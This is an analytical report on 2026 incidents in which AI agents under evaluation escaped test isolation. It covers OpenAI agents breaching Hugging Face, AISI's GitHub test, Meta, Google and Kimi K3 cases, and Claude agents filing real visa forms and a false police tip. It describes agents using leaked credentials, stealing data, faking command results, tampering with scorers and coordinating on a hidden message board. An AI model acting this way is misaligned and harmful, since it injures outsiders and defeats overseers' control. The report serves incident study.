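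Despite this finding, the test did have effects outside it. The most serious one recorded was in Demir's experiment. When he ran the agent's code in an isolated container, the agent briefly had full control of it. The agent explored the container, tried to keep its access, and watched for GitHub credentials, but it found none and did not escape.

This counts as unauthorised access, because Demir was examining the code and had not agreed to give anyone access. It is the highest level that any of the 19 actions is known to have reached. Running code in GitHub's 53 containers ranks lower, because GitHub built them to run untrusted code from anyone. It was misuse of a public service, like the false accounts and the invented senders. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind.

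AISI instead graded each action by its potential to cause harm. By that measure, the pull request is among the worst actions of the year, because if accepted, it could have infected the computers of people who installed an update.

AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because it depended on people being watchful. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Demir's experience supports this. He came across the malware while trying to improve his job prospects, and two confident strangers nearly talked him out of his conclusion. Gooding points out that maintainers rely on signals such as a contributor's history and other users' comments, and that an agent can now produce all of these itself. Her company sells protection against such attacks, but the myNetwork discussion illustrates her point.

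However, acceptance alone would not have infected anyone. The maintainer would also have had to release the new version, and users would have had to install it. According to Chaos Labs, the earlier versions of the malware could have compromised developers or users. The last version of the malware relied on an address inside the range and would not have worked anywhere else.

The margin was therefore narrowest for the early versions. Even if the maintainer had accepted one, the agent would have been no closer to its flag, because nothing in the range used myNetwork.

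## Tests whose isolation was broken: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

Unlike AISI, which had given its agents internet access, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. In July 2026 the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. They spent more than two days inside the company's systems and took private data, credentials and source code.

### One package server for every agent

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that, as Willison notes, was published on 11 May. According to METR, the instructions said the agent could use only the flaw it had been given and would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs within days of each other and let some of them continue for several days, whereas ExploitGym had allowed two hours.

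Each run had its own container, a closed-off compartment within a computer, with no direct connection to the internet. But two shared services could fetch things from outside: Artifactory, the package server, and WebCache, which gave some workloads limited access to web pages. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other as well as from the internet, but OpenAI had given them all the same login for Artifactory, where they could see traces of what other agents had downloaded.

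### Trouble in May and June

OpenAI's technical report traces the misuse of Artifactory to the spring, when agents were being trained rather than tested. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried server-side request forgery, an attack that gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on Artifactory.

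Four days later, another agent was missing a file, guessed that some other agent might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the collection grew into a message board. The shared login already allowed them to post, so they didn't have to break into anything.

The agents also began using other people's Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May, one of them searched the site for the missing file with an access token that a user had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May, agents with access to WebCache used more exposed tokens to create a repository on the site and run a small program there that relayed their requests to the rest of the internet. The same day, other agents got online through Artifactory.

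On 26 May, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face users' accounts by using their tokens without their consent. This was about two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the July attack.

In late June, agents working on ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that gave them administrator rights. They created accounts for themselves and ran their own commands on the server. This continued until 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI discovered the break-in the next day while investigating the outage. It rebuilt Artifactory, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw, but its incident managers did not yet understand what the message board meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

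The new defences failed within hours. The earliest runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC), and just after midnight an agent reached a public website for reporting bugs in Chromium, the software underlying Chrome. Artifactory still had other flaws. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that surrounded their containers. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them when it tried to go online from there, so it got online by exploiting Artifactory instead. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for a later version of Artifactory, although the agents may not have used all of them.

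### The message board

The rebuild had erased the old messages, but agents soon found another way to leave text on the server where others could read it. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

An agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task started the main board late on 8 July. It had correctly concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents, a small percentage of all the runs OpenAI had started, had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

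The agents also became fairly well organised, setting up mailboxes, rules for claiming work and ways to put another agent's plan on hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them.

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. The founder gave PHASEONE[big] its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work to other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

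The agents' coordination had limits. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. METR is also unsure how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much just distracted them.

Most of the agents' work was about cheating. Within hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct answer to any task without attacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected to be disqualified by the benchmark's second check, on whether an agent used the intended flaw. To get around that check, some tried to swap their targets for easier ones, and others tried to tamper with the scorer or with their own transcripts.

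METR found that agents had faked the results of commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, and it saw no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite the earlier part of its record. The agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer and hardly ever about fooling humans.

Several of these projects depended on agents that were willing to fail their own tasks. For example, to learn what happened when a target crashed, an agent had to crash one and risk never getting it back. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent volunteered to try to force a reset of its own container, and the others never heard from it again. They waited about ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

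OpenAI scored each run separately, so a volunteer had nothing to gain. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A test's safety case would miss this if it considered only what one agent can do in one container.

### From Artifactory to Hugging Face

The agents could already get online through Artifactory, but only clumsily. On 9 July, they found a container that was more convenient to use. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using it to run CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The customer had left open an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, saying the company's platform "was not compromised in any way".

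That is a fair defence of Modal, but it understates what the agents did. According to OpenAI, the access point required no login, but the agents still exploited the application behind it to take full control of the container. They then used the container as their base for the attack.

Also on 9 July, they found leaked login details for an account on another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They used the account to store attack tools and data.

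The next day, an agent found access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, all with write access, while METR mentions only two working ones. At first the agents used them fairly cautiously. Some asked the owners of private datasets for access, and a few requests succeeded.

The intrusion itself began at 04:38 on 11 July. An agent had uploaded a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in how Hugging Face processed such files, and one of the company's servers exposed its confidential settings as a result. These included credentials for the production systems that run the company's live service. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board.

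Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR found that the share of agents on the board that had joined rose from about 20% to over 90%. Shortly after 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 used a second flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and it later became one of the attack's main coordinators. OpenAI estimated that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines managed as one).

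At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the runs shut them down.

The attack slowed but did not stop, and much of the theft happened afterward. The remaining agents had lost their coordinators but still had the stolen credentials and everything on the board. Later that day, they downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account. That night they connected the container at Modal to Hugging Face's internal network, and just before 01:00 on 13 July they copied the company's source code.

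On 13 July, agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, describing it as a harmless diagnostic. The company's automatic tests ran the agents' code, but the change never became part of its software. Hugging Face locked the agents out the same day.

### What they took

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They had full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to one cluster, and they created a privileged workload in another. They downloaded four private code repositories.

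They also collected a wide range of credentials, including ones for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud services, production databases and staff messaging system, as well as dozens of keys for services run by other companies. An intruder can often use such credentials to do more harm than it has done so far, so the number of servers understates how serious the breach was.

Some private data may also have reached people outside OpenAI. The agents moved parts of it through public Hugging Face repositories, where anyone could have found it. They encrypted at least one archive first, but one agent copied rows directly from a private dataset into a public one.

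Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked the software it publishes, where a hidden change could have spread to many users, and found it clean.

The damage to others was more limited. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had entered four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI added that agents had also entered "a few accounts" in other evaluations.

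Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 19 July, agents broke out onto the underlying machines in OpenAI's research network and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. Some of that day's activity came from a different internal model, which used material that earlier agents had left on the server. The scale of harm to outsiders excludes these attacks, but they set off the alarm that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

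One agent involved in the events of 19 July eventually solved a task by developing a working attack on its target. It captured the flag at 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI began shutting down the tests.

### The view from Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. It could tell from the speed and number of actions that an AI system had carried it out, and it reported the break-in to the police. It thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without any. It didn't mention the possibility that a developer had switched the safeguards off for a test.

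The company's investigators wanted to use AI models to go through the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first had the kind of filters that were missing from OpenAI's test, and refused to process so much attack code. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and did in hours what they say would usually take days.

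In late July, Hugging Face followed up with a detailed technical timeline. A passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives the number of recovered actions as about 17,600, between the early morning of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. A summary of the timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, breaks the total down by day:

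| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Entering the internal network and code repositories |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data and covering tracks |

The total counts the actions that Hugging Face recovered from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used. News reports have tended to treat it as the size of the attack on the company, which is slightly different. About 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained secrets from any Hugging Face server. The total could also omit anything the agents did by another route.

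Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that most of the actions failed and "went nowhere", but that together they gradually opened a path. Hugging Face's main lesson is that AI agents make ordinary weaknesses more serious, because they can test many more routes and replace a failed one faster. Willison, summarising the timeline, says that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, but more slowly.

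He also concludes that the best models, when nothing holds them back, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found." The attack on Hugging Face makes that plausible, but hundreds of agents on the message board spent days looking for a general way to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that they had found one by 13 July.

Hugging Face describes its attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", while METR counted about 700 agents. They shared a base, tools and stolen credentials, so they must have looked much like a single persistent intruder from the outside.

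### The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol

The agents involved ran on two OpenAI models. METR estimates that about 95% used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's first statement called the research model a "pre-release model", which sounded as if it would soon be released. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents.

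The research model's agents took most of the first steps. They started the main board, found the Hugging Face tokens and discovered both of the flaws that gave access to the company's servers. They were also responsible for most of the later theft.

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents usually built on what other agents had already done. One repeated the attack that JAN183411 had used and ran code on a different server, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it from getting much further. Another took a production credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agent that copied private data into a public dataset was also a GPT-5.6 Sol agent. In AISI's test two weeks later, the same model again used access that another agent had left available.

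OpenAI hasn't published how many runs it gave each model, so nobody outside the company can tell which model was more likely to join in, or infer from the 5% that GPT-5.6 Sol is much better behaved. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a released model, running without its usual filters, took private data from a real company, which is the highest level on the scale.

### Did the agents know what they were doing?

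Unlike some of Anthropic's agents, OpenAI's seem not to have mistaken their real target for part of the exercise. METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it wasn't. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it for that, but it kept using its other stolen credentials.

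One agent found that it could send messages from the container at Modal and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The objection came from 38148c, even though that agent had found the leaked Hugging Face tokens and made the first breach of the company's servers. By contrast, the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test invented several people to deceive a stranger.

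METR found that the agents' ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a human.

### Stolen answers or a hidden scorer

OpenAI's first explanation, in its statement of 21 July, was that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". OpenAI had connected its tests with the break-in only the day before.

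METR came to a different conclusion in August. It found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code, or records of earlier runs that would show how it scored them. Some even thought part of the scorer might be running there.

To test this, METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have more than one reason.

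| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive was more common. METR also tried to identify each agent's main reason, and it labeled about 60% as chiefly after the scorer and about 30% as chiefly after solutions or other agents' records. But METR didn't have time to check the labels closely, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

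Stronger evidence is that the agents could already calculate the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal flags. A stolen working attack might have been useful, because it would have passed the second check they were worried about. But many were confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no working attack to steal.

Some facts fit OpenAI's version better. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. JAN183411 hoped to find earlier agents' attempts at its own task. The agents also took two private CyberGym files. But records of past attempts could have helped with either aim, so what the agents took doesn't show which version is right.

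METR's account is probably right for most of the agents that joined, and OpenAI's for a sizeable minority. Many had no precise plan and joined to look for something useful to share. OpenAI has largely kept its original view. In its technical report, it still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions and writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. That is true if the objective was to break into Hugging Face, but METR's evidence suggests that they failed if it was to beat the scorer.

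The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by not storing answers anywhere they might look. That would not have been enough for agents that were trying to understand a scorer. It would have helped them to know how OpenAI actually scored the test. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night.

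## Other reported cases, including tests outside cybersecurity

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have published long accounts of what their agents did. Less is public about the other cases of 2026, which are known mostly from press reports and short company statements. These cases include two more break-ins from Irregular's tests, a Chinese model that downloaded the answers to its own test, and Claude agents that sent visa applications and a false murder tip to real authorities during work unrelated to hacking.

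### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had got online through Irregular's mistake and exploited a flaw in a third-party service. The News relays a more serious account from The Information, whose unnamed sources said the model had broken into a company and altered its internal systems. The sources identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta advertises as its most capable model for coding and agent work. Meta did not confirm the name, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*.

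Meta's version amounts to unauthorised access, but if The Information's sources are right, the company suffered loss or damage.

Irregular's mistake explains how the model got online, but not what it did there. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the company was investigating and would publish "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

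Google's case became public in September, four months after it happened. Gemini was working on a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Sabin reports that it got into three companies, one by guessing passwords and the other two by using credentials it had found in a public repository. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

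The shared name helps explain why Gemini attacked one of these companies, but it probably doesn't explain the attacks on the other two. The model may have followed leads from one company to the next, or separate runs may have gone wrong in different ways.

Google says that Gemini ended each intrusion once it worked out that the company was real. If so, it behaved better than Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised its target as a real company and carried on. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, so all three cases are still unauthorised access. Google is the only source for this claim, and outsiders would need the transcripts to see how many warning signs the model passed before it stopped.

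### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Frontier Security, a US startup, was testing how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could defend computer systems. The Next Web (2026) describes the test sandbox as built on AISI's benchmark software. Frontier expected the sandbox to block outside access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

Kimi K3 explored its surroundings, found it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official repository and looked up the solutions. Frontier's researchers call this "specification gaming", according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Another common name is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

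The model had no working barrier to defeat, though several headlines called this an escape. According to Forkast, it also didn't try to exploit outside systems. Anyone may download a public repository, so the case falls below the first step on the scale. It spoiled only Frontier's test, because a score based on copied answers doesn't measure the model's skill at defence.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Wired that the episode suggests Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models. That would follow only if other models did not exploit the same kind of opening. OpenAI's agents went to far greater lengths to beat their test in July, so Moonshot's model is not the only one that cheats.

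The tester, rather than the developer, disclosed this case. This will often happen with open-weight models, because outsiders can test them on their own machines and the developer may never see the records. Anthropic and OpenAI could search their own logs after the summer's incidents, but Moonshot may have had no logs to search.

### Forms sent to real government offices

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four types of behaviour, seen partly in tests and partly when employees used Claude for their own work. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the details come from the press.

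The largest group of known actions is 20 visa applications. Two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times, in a passage Willison quotes, that Claude agents had submitted them through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and says they were for nonimmigrant visas, the kind tourists and students need.

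The agents were apparently supposed to use a practice version of the site. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that they submitted the real forms after the practice environments failed to load. Auton AI News, which published the article, is a small outlet, but the explanation is plausible because two of the Claude agents in Irregular's hacking tests also turned to real systems after losing their connection to the target.

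A different model invented a homicide and reported it to the Philadelphia police. EconoTimes says the model used the department's web portal for unsolved cases. *Anthropic, sistemi IA hanno compiuto azioni "non intenzionali" su siti governativi* (Pace, 2026), an Italian summary of reporting by The Washington Post, says the report went to an emergency number. The portal is more likely, since Anthropic describes sensitive forms on real websites and doesn't mention phone calls.

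The false tip could have done more harm than all the visa forms combined. A clerk can discard an incomplete application, but the police have to take a report of a killing seriously, and an invented one can waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on someone. Both still count as misuse of a public service on the scale.

Other agents obtained data without the required permission or payment. Pace describes one that used a design flaw in a state government's website to consult public records for free. The table shows the highest step each type of behaviour seems to have reached.

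| Behaviour Anthropic reported | Example in the press | Highest step, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | None | Unauthorised access, if the server belonged to an outsider |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Visa applications, false homicide report | Misuse of a public service |
| Getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Records on a state website | Unauthorised access |
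| Using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own web tool | None | Misuse of a public service at most |

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its hacking incidents. That seems right about the effects known so far, since nobody has reported stolen private data or damaged systems. But the visa form cases don't fit one common defence of agents in hacking exercises, which is that they were told to break into something and may have been mistaken only about the target. The agents filling in visa forms had no such instruction, and they still acted on a real government website when the practice one was missing.

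According to Pace, the State Department reported the visa applications, and Anthropic's internal review then found the other cases. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House, and changed the rule that had made the actions possible. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. EconoTimes describes a narrower change, in which Anthropic switched off some live web functions and added oversight, so some tests may still reach real websites.

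### OpenAI's smaller cases and its training runs

OpenAI said in its July update that its agents had accessed a "few accounts" in other evaluations, using login details exposed on the public internet. The company said it had seen no evidence of wider effects on the services or on other people's accounts, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. OpenAI did not name the services or the tests in the update, or give the number of accounts.

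These are cases of unauthorised access, even though the credentials were left exposed, because finding a credential doesn't make its use authorised. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the cases should be ranked as more serious without knowing what the agents read or changed.

More OpenAI cases became public in September and October, but at least some of them happened during training. In training, a developer has a model attempt tasks in order to change the model, whereas an evaluation only measures what the model can do.

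In the first case, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers found that OpenAI's agents had turned some public wikis, which any visitor can edit, into a message board. The agents had some access to the web for research tasks. For weeks, they exchanged thousands of messages to help each other, and Willison says they defaced a German wiki. A week after the researchers' report, three of the four published another, on an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, the public registry for software written in the Ruby language.

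The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for similar activity. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to its Wikidata service. Most of this is misuse of a public service. Willison's best guess is that the same agents, or a similar group, posted the messages on the other wikis. The dates support this guess, because the edits on Wikimedia's sites seem to have started on 12 May, one day after the first test edits on the other wiki. An agent also left the first note on OpenAI's package server on 12 May.

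OpenAI's agents were also involved in a breach of Medicare, which the journalist Victoria Kim covered from the Australian parliament in October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could immediately stop training if a model went online in ways it shouldn't. His answer suggests that this breach, too, happened during training.

Whether an agent was being trained or tested matters for prevention, although the harm to the owner of a defaced wiki is the same. An agent that misbehaves during an evaluation can harm outsiders and make its score unreliable. In training, it may also be rewarded for the misbehavior, which would make the next version of the model more likely to repeat it.

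### Collections of incidents and their limits

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the best-known collection of cases drawn from developers' own records. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents include agents escaping from sandboxes, giving themselves extra access rights, faking results and attempting cover-ups. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a large amount of unpublished information.

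The 44 incidents come from METR's study of agents that developers use inside their own companies, where much of the work is ordinary programming and research, so they are not a count of accidents in evaluations. The Decoder does not report what share happened in tests. An agent that fakes a result for an employee may also affect nobody outside the company.

METR's collection was also limited to incidents the developers had noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine by May, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, so the break-in can't be among METR's 44 incidents.

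Public databases have the opposite weakness, because they depend on news coverage. The AI Incident Database lists Meta's case under 5 August, the day the news broke, although the break-in must have happened earlier. The entry is otherwise careful, and includes the caveat that Meta had not confirmed the model's name or the fuller account of what happened inside the affected company.

According to a 7 April entry in the same database, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites during an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face became public more than three months later, so developers had some warning that an agent under test might act on the open internet.

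The AI Incident Database also covers accidents in ordinary use, which don't belong in a count of evaluation cases. In May 2025, for example, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright suit admitted that Claude had made citation errors in expert testimony. The part of Anthropic's October disclosure that concerns employees' everyday use should be left out too, but the company's four categories don't separate it from the tests.

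Automated collections add mistakes of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to write the summaries in its incident monitor. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) wrongly places Frontier's test in the UK, probably because the sandbox used British software. The page carries a warning not to treat its contents as the organisation's official view, but someone counting entries could easily conclude that two British tests went wrong that summer.

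Willison keeps a more reliable list on his blog under the label "accidental-cyberattacks", which had 20 posts by 10 October. He defines an accidental cyberattack as a real attack that happened while a lab was testing a model's hacking ability. Several of the posts are about Hugging Face, though. The visa forms and the wiki messages don't fit his definition because those agents weren't taking hacking tests.

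## Why the agents went beyond their tasks

When the agents in these cases left the scope of the test, they were mostly still trying to finish the tasks that testers had set them. Anthropic saw no evidence in its first three incidents of a model pursuing its own goal, and AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the range.

Testers and outside researchers have proposed several causes. The agents may have believed that everything they touched was simulated. Many had tasks that were broken or nearly impossible, and some had no instructions about where to stop. They also ran for a very long time, and their training may have rewarded similar behaviour. No single cause explains every case, and the mistaken belief in a simulation hardly fits the largest attack.

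### The belief that everything was a simulation

In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models had good reason to believe this because the prompt stated it. Each model also came across evidence that the prompt was wrong, and the three responded differently.

Opus 4.7, which attacked the company that shared its fictional target's name, worked out in all four runs that the company was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In its post, Anthropic gives this as the general reason the model carried on, but it reports this reasoning for only those two runs.

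Before publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 correctly noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Neither is good evidence, since a model's training data end before it is tested and the real present will always contain dates and names that it doesn't know. Mythos 5 never returned to the question. When automated scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

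The internal research model also assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated. It stopped when it realised that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic sees its behavior as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. The company also warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model worked in a different scenario, and the research model may have seen clearer evidence, since a stranger's cloud account is harder to explain away than an unfamiliar certificate. Mythos 5 could justify continuing only if the internet was fake, and it accepted very weak evidence that it was. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that in many of the summer's incidents the agents "had a sense they were doing something bad, but rationalized it." That description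 fits Mythos 5 and at least two of the Opus 4.7 runs, but it fits the research model less well.

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often knew they were going beyond their task, according to METR. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "outside intended scope" and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR checked this in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol may have made errors that METR didn't catch. METR also found that the model often adopted the agents' perspective uncritically, and worried that its summaries were too charitable to them. Such a bias would make the summaries understate the evidence that the agents knew they were doing wrong.

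AISI's evidence about what its own agents believed is mixed. Transcripts may never settle the question, because models don't always write down what they are considering. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that models often broke a test's rules without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. An agent that never mentions a possible real victim may have believed there was none, or may not have thought about whether there was one.

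Some models broke the rules even when they reasoned about them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two examples from the study. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These are only selected quotations, but they resemble the incidents, in which OpenAI's agents went ahead with the attack knowing it was out of scope and Mythos 5 found a reason why its attack was acceptable.

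### Tasks that nobody had solved

Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. For example, the agent that started OpenAI's main message board had to attack a program through a particular flaw, but the flaw couldn't be exploited because the program threw away the flawed output before anything else could use it. ExploitGym's designers included such tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. According to METR, the designers estimate that 30–40% of their tasks are impossible in this way.

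In its own results, OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Those two percentages understate the gap, because there were only 198 unsolved tasks and 700 solved ones. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board and solved tasks 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed. Even if all 198 unsolved tasks were discussed, at most about 15 of the solved ones were.

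This is strong evidence that use of the message board was correlated with task difficulty, but it doesn't prove that difficulty caused agents to cheat. An agent stops once it solves its task, so agents that can't solve theirs have more time to find the board. The figure doesn't separate the effect of this extra time from that of difficulty. It would also be misleading if OpenAI gave the unsolved tasks more runs or larger budgets, and the company hasn't said how it allocated them.

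An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The two estimates also disagree, since 30–40% of 898 is about 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. This may be because OpenAI counted any correct flag as a solution, including flags that agents got through a flaw other than the intended one.

Difficulty alone also can't have been enough. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which means at least 20,000. If it spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents took part in the board. On those assumptions, nearly three quarters of the agents with unsolved tasks never joined.

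Earlier experiments support a link between hopeless tasks and cheating. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes one in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Stockfish was too strong for both models, so its strength doesn't explain the difference between them.

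AISI had its own warning before the GitHub incident. In its study of cheating, AISI reports that it once gave a model a hacking task that a mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against a less secure design.

A hopeless task makes cheating more likely, but agents also cheat on tasks they could solve. AISI reports that in some of the July runs that went wrong, the agent already had the instructions it needed to solve the range as intended. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, found the same thing on a much larger scale. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a hacking benchmark on which Anthropic had reported near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 4.6. With ordinary instructions,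 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated.

### No stated limits

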